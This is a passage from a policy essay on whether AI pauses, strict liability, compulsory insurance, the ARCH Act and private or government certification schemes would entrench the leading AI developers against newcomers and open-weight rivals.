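Pause campaigners answer differently, because they want the leaders to stop too. If a regulator refused to license any model above a fixed capability level, the leaders would have nothing new to sell while others caught up. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a year-long halt would erase most of the lead, and customers could choose on price.

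This works only if followers are allowed to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. If the regulator lets companies keep selling their existing models but refuses every new application near the frontier, nobody else can build a model as good as the ones on sale. The pause would then protect the leaders better than any ordinary licence, much as the 1938 certificates protected existing airlines. ControlAI's plan to keep current products available while restricting more capable ones carries this risk. To avoid it, a law could let anyone match a model that is already on sale, or make the leaders withdraw those models as well. Campaigners would dislike the first option because more companies would have dangerous models, and customers would dislike losing products they already use.

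### Does strict liability favour the leaders too?

Sacks, one of licensing's loudest critics, would rely on product liability instead of an approval process, which is related to the movement's other demand, strict liability. A version of this approach starts in the EU on 9 December 2026, when, as Constantin notes, new rules will begin treating standalone software as a product under strict liability. Victims will still have to prove a defect, and the rules exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

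The economic reason to prefer liability, according to Erickson, is that a large company easily absorbs the fixed cost of an audit, whereas liability grows with the harm a product causes. This is broadly right, because a model with a million users will probably cause fewer injuries than one with a billion. For catastrophes, liability even favours small companies, since a start-up that can pay $5 billion has less to lose than a large company that can pay $500 billion.

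Compulsory insurance would reverse this advantage. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover and insurers charge 3%, or $30 million a year. A start-up with $60 million in revenue would spend half of it on the premium. If the law allowed it, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August according to Kahn, could set aside the $1 billion and pay no premium. Trout's rule against self-insurance would make Anthropic buy a policy too, but the premium would be less than 0.1% of its revenue. Tying the required cover to each model's dangerous capabilities would be fairer to small firms with weak models, but not to a small firm whose model is as dangerous as the leaders'.

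The ARCH Act would be hardest on large developers that publish their weights, because it makes them liable for models that others build from theirs. A closed developer can block suspicious customers and raise prices to cover its expected liability, but an open-weight developer cannot stop anyone from modifying its model and earns nothing from most of the people who do. Small open-weight developers would be exempt, since the act covers only companies that have done a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The burden would therefore fall on the companies best placed to offer a free alternative to the leaders' models. Chinese developers with no American assets could largely ignore the act.

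### Ball's private certification

Ball's 2025 framework is meant to provide oversight without either a government licence or open-ended liability. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers, and each developer could choose one or none. The certifier would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect the developer from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. Certifiers would compete on price, methods and technical standards. Ball also hopes they could pass safety information between companies that antitrust law discourages from sharing it directly.

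This weakens two of the four ways licensing could entrench the leading companies. No single office could refuse a newcomer, and a start-up could look for a certifier that understood its methods. A developer still waiting for a certificate could release its model anyway, at its own legal risk.

Ball's voluntary scheme depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. A developer that expects claims over misuse to cost it $5 million a year will not pay $10 million for certification, but it would if strict liability raised the expected cost to $100 million. The scheme might therefore need something like the ARCH Act to make certification worth buying, although certified developers would then escape much of the liability the act was meant to impose. The protection would also be worth most to the companies with the most users, while a start-up that few people would bother to sue would get little in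 return for paying for certification.

Competition between certifiers could also lower standards, because developers would choose their own examiners. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the obvious one is for the government to withdraw a lax certifier's authority. Officials might hesitate to do so if the certifier covered all the leading companies, because those companies would all lose their protection on the same day.

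Victims of misuse would bear much of the loss. The families of the 120 people killed by the pathogen, for example, could not sue a certified developer if the killers were its customers. An open-weight developer might fail the certifier's monitoring tests and so still be open to those suits, which means the scheme could favour closed models, as a licence would. The larger objection for pause campaigners is that a developer can decline to take part and keep training.

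Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a similar bargain with a government body in charge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would define the industry's best safety practices, and models that met them would gain protection from liability under state law for the category of risk those practices covered. The standard would rise as the industry improved. This would reward the leading companies for investing in safety, but newcomers would have to match the leaders' latest methods to get the same protection.
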